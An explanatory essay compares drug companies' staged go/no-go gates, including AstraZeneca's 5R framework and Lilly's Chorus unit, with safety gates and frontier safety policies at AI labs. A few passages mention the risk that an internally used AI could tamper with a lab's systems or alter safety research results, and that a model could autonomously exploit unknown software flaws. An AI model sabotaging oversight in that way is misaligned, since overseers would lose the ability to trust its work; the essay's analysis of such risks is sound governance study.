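# Staged go or no-go gates for AI development: lessons from drug company pipeline reforms

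## How drugs and AI models move through stages

Drug companies and AI labs both develop their products in stages. A go/no-go gate is a planned decision between stages about whether a project continues, continues with limits, goes back for rework or stops, based on criteria the organisation set beforehand. From about 2010, several large drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly and Pfizer, changed how they ran their gates. They stopped rewarding the number of drugs in their pipelines and began to end weak projects earlier, on stronger evidence. AI labs have far less practice at stopping projects, and the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are still working out where to put their gates and what should count as failing one.

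### One drug, from target to approval

A new drug usually starts from a target, most often a protein that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. Chemists test many compounds against the target, improve the promising ones and choose one as the candidate drug. Researchers then run formal safety tests in cells and animals to look for toxicity. In the United States, the company next applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people. The FDA has 30 days to allow the trials or place them on hold, according to *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research.

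Phase I trials test how much of a drug people can tolerate and what its immediate side effects are. They last several months and enroll 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. In Phase II, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works and for further side effects. These trials are too small to establish whether patients benefit, so Phase III trials test that in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. If the results are good, the company applies for approval and continues to monitor safety after the drug goes on sale.

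In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) used negotiated trial contracts from 2000 to 2018 to estimate the cost of each stage. The table gives their averages across all disease areas, in 2018 dollars. A company typically runs two or three trials in a phase, so a whole phase involves more people than a single trial. The last column adds up the spending on a single drug.

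| Stage | People per trial | Cost of stage | Share that go on to the next step | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | none | $11.8m | 68.0% | $11.8m |
| Phase I | 51 | $7.1m | 60.2% | $18.9m |
| Phase II | 235 | $21.0m | 35.9% | $39.9m |
| Phase III | 630 | $89.3m | 65.5% | $129.2m |
| FDA review | none | $2.6m | 88.3% | $131.8m |

A drug that fails at the end of Phase III has used up nearly seven times as much money as one that fails at the end of Phase I. The effect on a whole portfolio is easier to see with 100 drugs that enter laboratory and animal testing. On these averages about 27 of them fail in Phase I, at a total cost of roughly $510 million. Only about 5 fail in Phase III, yet those 5 cost around $650 million. The largest bill comes from Phase II, where about 26 drugs fail after consuming more than $1 billion between them. (The sums assume that every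 failing drug pays in full for its last stage, which overstates the cost where a company stops a trial early.)

Late failure also wastes years. Clinical development took a median of 10 years from end to end in 2025, according to the health data company IQVIA (2026), and money tied up for that long could have earned a return elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average outlay on one approved drug at $172.7 million. The figure rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failed drugs included, and then to $879.3 million with the cost of capital.

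Attrition is the share of projects that stop or fail before reaching the market. A success rate is the share of projects entering one stage that complete another, and it means little unless both stages are stated. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) found a success rate of 13.8% from the start of Phase I to approval for company-sponsored programmes between 2000 and 2015. They traced each pairing of a drug with a disease through the phases and assumed that the drug had passed any phase missing from the record. The older method, which multiplies the observed pass rates of the separate phases, gave 6.9% on the same data. Counting only each drug's lead disease gave 21.6%. These estimates differ threefold even though they come from one database, which is a reason for caution when any company reports that its success rate has gone up.

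*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 publications and found that about 91% of drugs entering Phase I in the 2010s failed to reach approval, compared with about 90% in the 1960s and 80% in the 1980s. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and they favour poor prediction from animals as the explanation, but the failure rates come from other people's studies. More recent figures in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) show industry-wide success rates unchanged from the year before. A small group of programmes that used AI, all at young companies, passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above their peers, but their advantage disappeared in Phase II.

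### The two ways a gate can go wrong

A false go is a decision to continue a project that should have stopped, and a false stop is a decision to end one that would have turned out well. Suppose a company has ten drugs that have finished Phase II. Four would succeed in Phase III and win approval, and six would fail, but nobody knows which. The company sends five through the gate to Phase III, where three succeed and two fail. It has made two false goes, which cost about $89 million each, and one false stop, because it dropped a drug that would have succeeded. Without a gate, it would have spent about $536 million on the six failures.

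If the gate were stricter and passed only two drugs, both of them good, the success rate from Phase III entry to approval would rise from 60% to 100%, but the company would have dropped half of its working medicines. A bad gate can therefore produce a high success rate. A failed trial reveals a false go, but a false stop usually goes unnoticed because nobody runs the trial that would have exposed it.

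### One AI model, from trial run to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A lab begins by training cheap miniature versions to compare data and settings. In pretraining, it then trains the full-sized model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts that text well. This takes very large numbers of chips and is among the most expensive steps. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. RL once added only modestly to the total cost but has become a major expense.

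The risk of harm grows as a model moves through the stages. A miniature model can do little damage. A half-trained large model is mainly dangerous if somebody steals its weights. During RL, a model may start to run code and use software tools, so its own actions can cause harm if the training environment is poorly isolated. Internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff and systems use the model, exposes real code and data to it before any customer has seen it.

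The passage of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, through these later stages is unusually well documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes early signs in training that it would be very capable. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, a check for behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend, before it opened an early version to widespread internal use. It had not done this for any earlier model. The review went well and internal use began on 24 February. Using the model then exposed problems in the company's safety processes, so the review had not been enough.

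Anthropic staff relied heavily on Mythos Preview for coding and generating data. In its risk update on the model, Anthropic analyses the danger that an AI with this kind of access could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had built new safeguards.

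An AI model can be useful to the lab that built it, and can do damage there, well before the lab decides whether to sell it. Drug trials have no close counterpart to this stage. A candidate drug is harmless in a freezer and reaches people only in a trial that a regulator has allowed to proceed.

Testing also showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. The project continued with limits, one of the four outcomes of a gate. But the company states that its written safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic made the decision based on the evidence at the time, and a lab under more commercial pressure could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

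General release came with the next model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions with identical weights. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, automatic filters that detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity filter triggers, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions and went only to vetted partners. Drug companies have fewer ways to fix a product that fails. If chemists alter a molecule that failed in Phase III, they have a new drug, which must start again near the beginning. A lab can retrain a model or add safeguards around it, so AI gates should lead to rework or limited release more often than to termination.

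By the time a finished model faces its main safety tests, the lab has already paid for pretraining and RL, much as a drug company has paid for nearly everything by the end of Phase III. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) argued for a "shift left", a software engineers' term for dealing with safety early in development. Some of this now happens. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ran from choosing pretraining data to grading answers during RL. But improving the early stages of training is different from deciding early whether to continue.

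### What AI labs have put in writing

A frontier safety policy is a lab's published account of how it will keep severe risks from its models at an acceptable level. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most work the same way. The company defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen protection or halt. It runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached one. If so, it applies safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and tighter security around the model's weights, and if these are not good enough, it holds back the model.

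OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat is at the "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet that standard, the policy is to halt further development. (OpenAI did pause training in August 2026, in circumstances described below.)

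METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, deployment safeguards in all twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The policies differ more than these totals suggest. METR included NVIDIA in the eight because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but did not count it among the nine with thresholds. A gate during training needs at least a threshold and a condition for halting development, and only seven companies had both.

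The criteria vary just as much. Microsoft judges capability qualitatively, while xAI uses numerical thresholds. One xAI threshold sets a very low bar, allowing deployment if a model is dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. Timing also differs, with Microsoft checking models during pretraining, after it and before deployment, while Anthropic's policy at the time called for a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, so METR's comparison describes policies as of late 2025.

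Some companies also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At Google DeepMind, for example, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. The same rule applies to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research.

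On paper, AI labs already have stages, tests and stopping rules, but they lack the drug industry's long record of projects that did stop. Most drugs that fail do so because they work too poorly or harm patients, and a company loses little by giving up a drug that does not work. The AI models that cross capability thresholds are the ones that can do a great deal, so the model a lab may have to hold back is often the one it most wants to sell. A false go on a dangerous model can also hurt people who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a false go in Phase III mainly costs the company money. It is therefore an open question which parts of the drug companies' reforms would work at an AI lab and which depended on conditions that labs do not share.

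## AstraZeneca: from counting candidates to the five-R framework

The Swedish company Astra and the British company Zeneca merged in 1999 to form AstraZeneca. Between 2004 and 2007 it gave up five drugs in late-stage development, including a stroke treatment and a diabetes medicine, but its early pipeline looked strong. In Pharmafile's *The Pharmafocus Interview* (2008), the head of drug discovery, Jan Lundberg, said the company had learned to spot dangerous molecules early. In 2000 it abandoned about 40% of its candidate drugs before human trials, usually over safety, but by 2007 the share had fallen to 12%. A record 36 candidates entered Phase I that year, up from 22 the year before.

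Those numbers could reflect better molecules or a growing reluctance to stop them. AstraZeneca's own scientists later found a good deal of that reluctance when they reviewed 142 projects from 2005 to 2010, all for small-molecule drugs, which are made by chemical synthesis rather than in living cells. According to Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, they finished the review in 2011 and published it in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in May 2014. Pfizer was then trying to buy AstraZeneca for $117 billion, and the board was telling shareholders that the pipeline was worth more. The reviewers were employees and shareholders from a division that had been under new leadership since 2010, so they had some reason to present the reforms favourably and perhaps to be harsh about the earlier years.

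The reviewers traced much of the trouble to AstraZeneca's practice of judging research teams by the number of compounds they had in active testing. A team therefore gained by advancing any molecule that met the minimum standard of evidence. Mene Pangalos, who came from Pfizer in 2010 and ran early development, gives the same account in pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. The company was among the industry's leaders in putting candidates into trials but among the worst at launching them. About half of the molecules it put into clinical development were back-ups.

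A back-up is a reserve molecule developed in case the lead candidate fails, so it is useful only if it might not fail for the same reason. AstraZeneca's back-ups were often minor variations on the lead, and the company had no reason to expect them to do better on any measure. One project had seven back-ups, which all failed in preclinical tests because of the same toxicity finding. Those seven made the pipeline look larger but added almost nothing to the project's chance of success.

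AI labs can make the same mistake. Models trained from the same pretrained base share much of what they learned from it, including its flaws. If several of them pass a safety test, those passes are weaker evidence than the same number of passes from independently trained models.

### Why a high pass rate in Phase I was a bad sign

BioPharma Dive compares the success rates in the review with industry-wide rates. The table's last two columns apply these rates to 100 drugs entering Phase I.

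| Phase | AstraZeneca, 2005 to 2010 | Industry | AstraZeneca drugs left | Industry drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% | 59 | 48 |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% | 9 | 14 |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% | 5 | 9 |

A high pass rate in Phase I may mean that a company's drugs are good, or that the company is reluctant to stop them. If AstraZeneca's drugs had been better than average, they should have done at least as well as other companies' drugs in Phase II, where companies first test whether a drug works in patients. They did about half as well, so AstraZeneca's lead of 11 drugs after Phase I consisted largely of false goes.

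At the average stage costs from the previous section, taking 100 drugs through the three phases would cost roughly $2.7 billion with AstraZeneca's pass rates and $3.0 billion with the industry's. AstraZeneca's total is lower because fewer of its drugs reached the costly Phase III. But each drug that completed Phase III would have cost it about $520 million, against $320 million for the industry. These estimates isolate the effect of the pass rates, and AstraZeneca's real costs were certainly different. BioPharma Dive also cites a calculation from *Forbes* that the company spent $38.2 billion on research and development over ten years and launched four new drugs.

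The timing of failure matters even when the overall success rate is the same. In *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, Roland and Baker model two hypothetical companies with the same costs per drug in each phase and the same development times. Both bring 10% of the drugs that enter Phase I as far as an application for approval. The company whose drugs mostly fail early spends $2.9 billion per approval, and the one whose drugs fail late spends $3.5 billion. They add that the second company's early research division could look like a high performer because it delivers many molecules with good pass rates, while the late-stage division would take the blame when those molecules failed. AstraZeneca's teams likewise earned credit for getting a molecule into trials years before anyone knew whether it worked.

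The first safety gate at an AI lab can mislead in the same way. If nearly every model passes, the models may be safe or the tests may be too easy, and the lab can only tell which by recording the problems that turn up later. The lab does learn faster than a drug company, because internal use can expose problems soon after a review, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, while a false go in Phase I may take years to discover.

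### What separated failures from successes

More than half of AstraZeneca's closed projects ended because of safety problems, mostly organ damage. BioPharma Dive reports that safety accounted for 62% of failures in Phase I, so the early screening that Lundberg praised in 2008 was still missing many unsafe molecules. Some safety failures came as late as Phase II, after the company had spent heavily on the drugs.

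Lack of efficacy was the next most common cause, and in Phase II it was the main one. Krol reports that in 40% of the projects that closed for this reason, the teams said they had lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Phase II often has two parts, a small early test (Phase IIa) and a larger one that compares doses (Phase IIb). More than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target as late as Phase IIb, when they were already giving the drugs to patients.

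Projects with better evidence failed less often. Where the team reported a known genetic link between the target and the disease in humans, only 27% of projects had failed in Phase II by the time of the review. Genetic evidence is valuable because it resembles an experiment that has already taken place in people. If people who inherit a variant that weakens a protein get the disease less often, there is reason to think a drug that blocks the protein would work.

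Teams that began testing with a biomarker for efficacy had a failure rate of only 18% in Phase IIb. This kind of biomarker is a measurement in the body, such as the level of a substance in the blood, that shows whether a drug is having the effect that should help the patient. It can show within weeks that a drug is doing nothing, when it might take a year to tell from the disease itself.

The 73% and 82% of projects that had not failed included some that were still running, so not all were successes. The teams also described their evidence in retrospect, and people whose drug has failed may remember more doubt about the target than they felt at the time. Diseases with good genetic data or biomarkers may simply be easier to treat. The pattern makes biological sense, but it comes from one company's records and nobody assigned the projects at random.

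### The five questions

AstraZeneca turned the findings into the 5R framework, which it adopted in 2011. The five Rs are right target, right tissue, right safety, right patient and right commercial potential. The project team answers a question about each R at a gate.

The question about the target is whether it drives the disease. In a research brochure, AstraZeneca (2021) says it wants targets "with a strong link to disease". Human genetics provides some of the best evidence of such a link, because results in animals and laboratory cells often fail to carry over to patients. According to *In Vitro Cancer Models*, the problem is especially bad in cancer research, where scientists are less confident in their targets than in other fields.

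The target question improves the odds of success, but trials are still needed because even a well-supported target can be wrong. CCR5, a protein on immune cells, seemed to contribute to rheumatoid arthritis. People with an inherited variant that disables it appeared to get the disease less often, and drugs that block it held back arthritis in rats and monkeys. AstraZeneca tested its own CCR5 blocker in patients. Other researchers tested a similar drug, maraviroc, in a placebo-controlled trial and found no efficacy.

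Right tissue concerns whether enough of the drug reaches the place where it should act and has the intended effect there. Researchers measure bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, and track how the drug's concentration in the body rises and falls. For a drug that acts on the brain, a scan can sometimes show how much of the target the drug occupies.

The answer determines what the company can learn from a failed trial. If the drug acted strongly on its target and patients did not improve, the target was probably wrong, and the company can close the whole project, including any back-up compounds. If too little of the drug reached its target, the company learns almost nothing about the idea behind the trial. Tests of dangerous abilities in AI models have a similar weakness. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it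 out, and only the first reason should reassure the lab.

Under right safety, the team has to show a comfortable margin between the dose that helps and the dose that harms. *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma* says teams should also understand two further risks: damage to DNA, and drug breakdown products that react with the body's molecules. AstraZeneca wants to settle as much of this as possible before the first trial, using "humanised systems", which are laboratory models based on human biology. Some of these models were still unproven in 2021, ten years after the reform began. The company was then refining and validating a miniature beating heart, which it hoped to use on its own compounds the following year. If the team with the seven near-identical back-ups had faced the safety question early, it might have dropped the whole family after the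 first one or two.

The "right patient" criterion covers which patients stand to benefit most and whether doctors can identify them. A drug that greatly helps one patient in ten can look useless in a trial that averages over all ten, so teams need a test that picks out likely responders, ideally before Phase II. For example, AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib works against tumours that have become resistant to earlier drugs through a mutation called T790M, which doctors can look for in fragments of tumour DNA in the blood. AstraZeneca reports that 90% of its pipeline took this kind of approach by 2021, compared with 10% in 2009. The approach improves the chance of success, but a drug for a narrower group usually has a smaller market.

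Right commercial potential means that the drug would offer something existing treatments lack, to enough patients who need it. Companies commonly judge this by estimating net present value, the profits they expect over a drug's life converted into today's money. Pangalos has little faith in these estimates. He told pharmaphorum's audience at an industry summit that he had seen many companies, including AstraZeneca, make poor decisions because commercial staff promised that targeting a different disease would make the drug a $2 billion product. The companies often ended up testing the wrong dosing schedule or the wrong patients. According to *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products*, AstraZeneca has also warned against relying too much on commercial forecasts, because a drug's value may change before it launches.

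A lack of demand is a sound reason to stop a drug early, but high expected sales do not make it more likely to work. AI labs should be even more careful with this fifth question, because expected revenue has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

### Culture as the sixth factor

The 2014 review added a sixth factor, the right culture. Culture matters because a team whose standing depends on how many compounds it has in testing can usually find a favourable answer to all five questions. Pangalos described the change as a move from "milestone seeking behaviour" to "truth seeking behaviour". Teams used to succeed when their molecule reached the next step, whereas managers now ask scientists whether they truly believe a drug will become a medicine that differs from existing ones and meets a medical need.

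Belief alone would be a poor criterion, since scientists also sincerely believe in drugs that fail. The changes to what teams had to produce were more useful. Krol reports that by 2014 the company expected teams to state their hypothesis about how the drug would affect the disease. It also encouraged them to look for biomarkers, patient groups likely to respond, and diagnostic tests to accompany the drug. Once a team has written down its hypothesis, the company can decide in advance which result would count against it. The early portfolio was also much smaller than it had been three years before, which suggests that the company stopped or declined projects it would once have advanced.

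Pascal Soriot, who became chief executive in 2012, also narrowed research to the areas where he thought AstraZeneca could compete. The company announced that it would close its old research base near Manchester and move to Cambridge. An outsider cannot easily separate the effect of better questions from those of new leaders, fewer disease areas and a large reorganisation.

AstraZeneca still counts projects. Its performance indicators in the 2021 annual report include the number of new drugs that started or progressed in Phase II (nine) and the number of decisions to invest in Phase III (23, including major new uses of existing drugs). Tracking totals for the whole company is different from judging each team by its own count. But the managers who answer for the totals may still pass the pressure down to their teams, and an organisation that wants honest go or no-go decisions has to watch for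 that.

### What happened to the success rate

In January 2018 AstraZeneca's scientists published their results in the same journal. The success rate from nomination as a candidate drug to completion of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005 to 2010 to 19% in 2012 to 2016. The company therefore needed about five candidates for each drug that completed Phase III, down from 25. Roland and Baker note that success rates improved in every phase while the total number of projects fell. The 2014 review had reported an initial fall in Phase I's inflated pass rate, as one would expect from a stricter gate, and a rise in Phase II success.

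The annual report for 2021 gives a success rate of 23% for the same stages, against an industry average of 14%. By the company's own figures, it went from far below the average to well above it, with most of the gain in the first few years.

The speed of that early gain is a reason for caution. Clinical development takes about ten years, so very few drugs that AstraZeneca nominated after 2011 could have completed Phase III by 2016. The 19% must therefore combine the pass rates of different drugs in different phases, and most of those in Phase III would have started under the old system. Part of the improvement probably came from dropping weak drugs from the inherited pipeline. That is a benefit of better gates, but it does not show that the new candidates were better than the old ones.

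A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more medicines. A company gets four drugs through Phase III whether it nominates 100 candidates and succeeds with 4% or nominates 21 and succeeds with 19%. Nominating fewer saves a great deal of money, but patients gain nothing extra unless the company spends the savings well. AstraZeneca's output does seem to have grown. It won first major approvals for five new products in 2021, compared with four launches in the ten years before the takeover fight. But two of the five were for Covid-19, and AstraZeneca supplied one of those, its vaccine, under an agreement with Oxford University.

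BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credits AstraZeneca with openness but objects that its data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A company can raise its success rate by choosing easier problems, and the framework could encourage this because it emphasizes strong prior evidence, which new targets lack at first. BioCentury argues that a better test is whether the framework can speed up work on novel biology. By the end of 2021, newer types of drug, such as cell therapies, made up 30% of AstraZeneca's early pipeline. Those projects had yet to face Phase III, so the objection stands even with the 23% figure.

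AI labs constantly face the harder version of this problem, because each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones could not. A test that worked on the last generation may not work on the next.

The 2018 analysis by the company's scientists also discusses where the framework failed, and a success rate of 19% still means that about four candidates in five do not get through Phase III. The analysis cannot show which of the changes mattered most because, as *Six decades of evidence* points out, AstraZeneca changed its target validation, biomarkers, choice of patients and safety testing together.

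### Olaparib, a possible false stop

Stricter gates carry the opposite risk, and AstraZeneca came close to losing an important cancer drug, olaparib. Olaparib blocks PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair their DNA. The BRCA genes also help repair DNA, so a tumour with a faulty BRCA gene depends more heavily on its remaining repair routes. A PARP inhibitor can therefore kill the tumour while sparing healthy cells. Researchers had published this idea by 2005, and in 2009 others reported on a trial of PARP inhibition in people with inherited BRCA mutations.

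AstraZeneca nevertheless wrote olaparib off as a failure. According to pharmaphorum, its scientists then found that the drug could help a subgroup of patients whose disease involved a BRCA mutation, and the company resumed development because they insisted. The renewed work was in ovarian cancer, and the drug later reached the market as Lynparza.

Whether the first decision was a mistake depends on what AstraZeneca knew at the time. A company can reasonably stop a drug because of weak results and still be wrong. But the reason to expect a benefit in patients with BRCA mutations had been in print for years, so a serious review of the right-patient question should have included a separate analysis of their results before AstraZeneca stopped the project.

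That argument needs limits, because almost any failed trial contains some subgroup that did well by chance. A team free to search for one afterwards can keep a bad drug in development indefinitely. Olaparib's case was stronger because researchers already had a biological reason to expect that subgroup to respond. A gate can allow for such cases if, before the trial, the team names the patients most likely to respond, and if scientists can reopen a decision when they have new evidence about that group.

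AI labs can reverse a decision to stop more easily than drug companies in one respect, because they can store a model's weights. But they have less time to do it, because a newer model may make the old one obsolete within months.

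## Eli Lilly: failing earlier and cheaper

Eli Lilly had the same problem for a different reason. One of its major products lost patent protection in 2001, and the company moved its resources to several drugs close to launch. Roland and Baker report that this left a gap in the early pipeline. Between 2005 and 2010, only 17% of Lilly's drugs succeeded in Phase III, and Lilly thought a shortage of good molecules from the early stages might be the cause.

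In 2010 Steven Paul, who had led Lilly's research laboratories, and six co-authors proposed a remedy called "quick win, fast fail" in *How to improve R&D productivity*, a paper that analysts still use to estimate what drugs cost to develop. A conventional company puts many molecules into human trials and learns in Phase II or Phase III which ones work. Under Paul's model, the company investigates the biggest doubts before those expensive trials, using small studies to establish proof of concept, meaning early evidence in people that a drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects. Fewer drugs then reach the late stages, those that do are more likely to succeed, and the company spends the savings on finding better targets and molecules.

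### The productivity equation

Paul and colleagues summed up the economics in one formula:

productivity = (projects in progress × probability of success × value) ÷ (cycle time × cost)

Projects in progress are the drugs the company is developing at a given time. The probability of success is the chance that one of them reaches the market, and value is what a launched drug is worth. Cycle time is how long a project takes from start to launch, and cost is what the company spends on each project.

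The first two terms, multiplied together and divided by cycle time, give the number of launches per year. A company with 20 projects, each lasting ten years with a 10% chance of success, finishes two projects a year and launches one drug every five years on average. The other two terms give the value of a launch relative to the cost of a project. *R&D Implementation in a Department of Laboratory Medicine and Pathology* distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness, and a company can improve either one without the other. Efficiency here means producing more drugs for the same money, and effectiveness means producing drugs that do more for patients.

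The formula is more useful as a guide to direction than for calculation, and a careless reader could use it to justify AstraZeneca's old habit of counting molecules. Doubling the number of projects doubles the top line of the formula, but it also doubles total spending. If the extra molecules are weaker, the probability of success falls, and if they compete for the same staff, every project takes longer.

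*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) points to the sensitivity analysis in Paul's paper, which varied each input to measure its effect on cost per launch. Four of the six most influential inputs were probabilities of success. Hopeful project teams are also most likely to overstate these inputs, and Lilly has had an independent review board estimate them since 1997.

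### Failing earlier and failing less

The cost of one launch depends on how many drugs must enter each phase, which can be calculated backwards from approval. In Paul's baseline, regulators approve 91% of submissions, so a company needs an average of 1.10 submissions for each approval. If 70% of drugs pass Phase III, the company needs 1.57 drugs to enter that phase, and the same calculation continues back to Phase I.

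| Stage | Success rate | Cost per project | Projects needed per launch | Cost per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 54% | $15m | 8.55 | $128m |
| Phase II | 34% | $40m | 4.62 | $185m |
| Phase III | 70% | $150m | 1.57 | $235m |
| Submission | 91% | $40m | 1.10 | $44m |
| Phase I to launch | 11.7% | | | $592m |

The $592 million leaves out laboratory and animal work and the cost of capital. Including them brings Paul's estimate to $1,867 million at 2011 prices, according to the Office of Health Economics, a British research group quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *What does a new drug cost*. The group's own estimate was $1,506 million.

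Some of the inputs are more certain than others. The Phase II rate agrees well with later data. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) reports that 34.5% of drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III, but only 59% moved from Phase III to an application, well below the assumed 70%. Phase III costs are less certain still. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) cites Paul's paper for a figure of $163 million, which would raise the total to $613 million. Sertkaya and colleagues found an average of only $89 million in the trial contracts they analysed. The differences between scenarios are therefore more informative than the totals.

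A company can improve on the baseline by catching in Phase II some of the drugs that would have failed in Phase III, or by bringing better drugs into Phase II so that fewer fail.

| | Baseline | Failing earlier | Failing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II success | 34% | 28% | 50% |
| Phase III success | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Phase I to launch | 11.7% | 11.7% | 17.2% |
| Drugs entering Phase I per launch | 8.55 | 8.55 | 5.81 |
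| Drugs entering Phase III per launch | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.57 |
| Cost per launch | $592m | $551m | $492m |

Failing earlier saves about $41 million, or 7%, because the company pays for fewer Phase III programmes that end in failure. Having fewer candidates fail saves $100 million, or 17%, because each launch needs fewer than six candidates instead of nearly nine. Roland and Baker find that a real company with a weak Phase II record would cut its cost per approval from $3.8 billion to $2.5 billion, including the cost of capital, if it raised its Phase II success rate to the median for big drug companies.

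Both improvements cost money. To fail earlier, a company needs more revealing tests in Phase II, and it must run them on all 4.62 drugs that enter that phase. If the better tests add more than about $9 million per drug, the saving is gone. Failing less often depends on work done before Phase I, such as choosing targets with genetic support. The company could spend up to $17 million more per candidate on that work and still break even. Most of AstraZeneca's five questions are meant to reduce failures, although a team that answers them honestly will also stop some projects sooner.

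The "failing earlier" column also rests on the generous assumption that tightening the Phase II gate stops no drugs that would have succeeded in Phase III. In the baseline, 34 of every 100 drugs in Phase II pass, and about 24 of those later succeed in Phase III. The stricter gate passes only 28, six fewer, yet the same 24 succeed.

Real tests are rarely that precise. If two of those six drugs would have succeeded, the cost per launch is $597 million, slightly more than with the original gate. If the company raises the bar without new evidence, the six will be the same mix of good and bad drugs as the rest, and the cost rises to $659 million. A stricter gate saves money only if it rests on better evidence, which depends on what *When Quality Beats Quantity* calls predictive validity, or how closely an early result tracks the later one that matters.

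### Chorus and the decisive experiment

Lilly had been trying out a version of this approach since 2001 in a small unit called Chorus. Owens, Raddad and colleagues describe Chorus in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015) as an operationally independent organisation inside Lilly that takes drugs from candidate selection to clinical proof of concept. It was still running when they wrote.

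The fullest account of Chorus's early years is Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008). Chorus then had 24 staff, 15 of them senior scientists. They designed the experiments and studied the results. Outside the unit, 75 suppliers did most of the manufacturing, toxicology and clinical work, and 50 experts gave advice. About 80% of the budget went to this network, so Chorus could take on or drop a molecule without leaving laboratories idle.

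Chorus valued an experiment by how far it would shift a drug's estimated chance of launch, in either direction. If the estimate is 30%, a study that can only move it to 28% or 32% is hardly worth running, however cheap it is, while one that will move it to either 5% or 60% may settle whether to continue. Staff looked for the simplest trial that would produce a large shift, and revised their plans weekly or even daily as data came in. Nobody at Chorus followed a molecule into later development, so the staff had little to gain from a favourable result.

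One of its cases was a psychosis drug that the article calls X32, which Lilly began working on in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that very little of it reached the central nervous system, the kind of failure AstraZeneca's "right tissue" question is meant to catch. The project team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and carried on. In 2006 managers gave X32 to Chorus, which ran a new set of small clinical experiments and showed within seven months that the drug had no therapeutic benefit.

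Chorus also rescued 4AB, a treatment for neurological disorders that Lilly had dropped before human trials because similar molecules affected patients' vision. Chorus found a new biomarker for efficacy and ran several small trials, in which the drug caused no visual problems and looked likely to help. By 2008 it was in late Phase II. Lilly's original decision seems to have been a false stop, and a fairly small amount of evidence about the drug itself was enough to reverse it.

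By the end of 2007, Chorus had taken on 19 candidates and finished work on seven, recommending four for full development and three for termination. It accounted for a tenth of Lilly's early-development spending but, according to Harvard Business Review, supplied a much larger share of the molecules heading for late Phase II. It worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost, and in some cases saved 12 to 24 months.

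These figures are encouraging, but they don't come from a controlled comparison. Managers chose which molecules to send to Chorus, and they may have picked ones with a single clear doubt that a small trial could settle. Some molecules had also been in development for years before Chorus received them. Chorus reached its verdict on X32 in seven months, but five years of conventional development had already identified the problem. The four molecules that Chorus recommended had not yet been through Phase III trials, so in 2008 nobody could know how many of its "go" decisions were right.

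Doing the least work first also delays the drugs that succeed. Chorus could test a molecule made by a crude process unsuitable for large trials or sale. If the drug passed, somebody still had to develop a proper manufacturing process, which a conventional team would already have started. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* gives another example, the two-year studies of whether a drug causes cancer, which companies often begin before proof of concept. At Paul's Phase II success rate, about two-thirds of the drugs that enter that phase fail there, and the money spent on their cancer studies is wasted. For the remaining third, starting early may bring the launch forward by up to two years. A company that urgently needs new products could reasonably pay for the head start.

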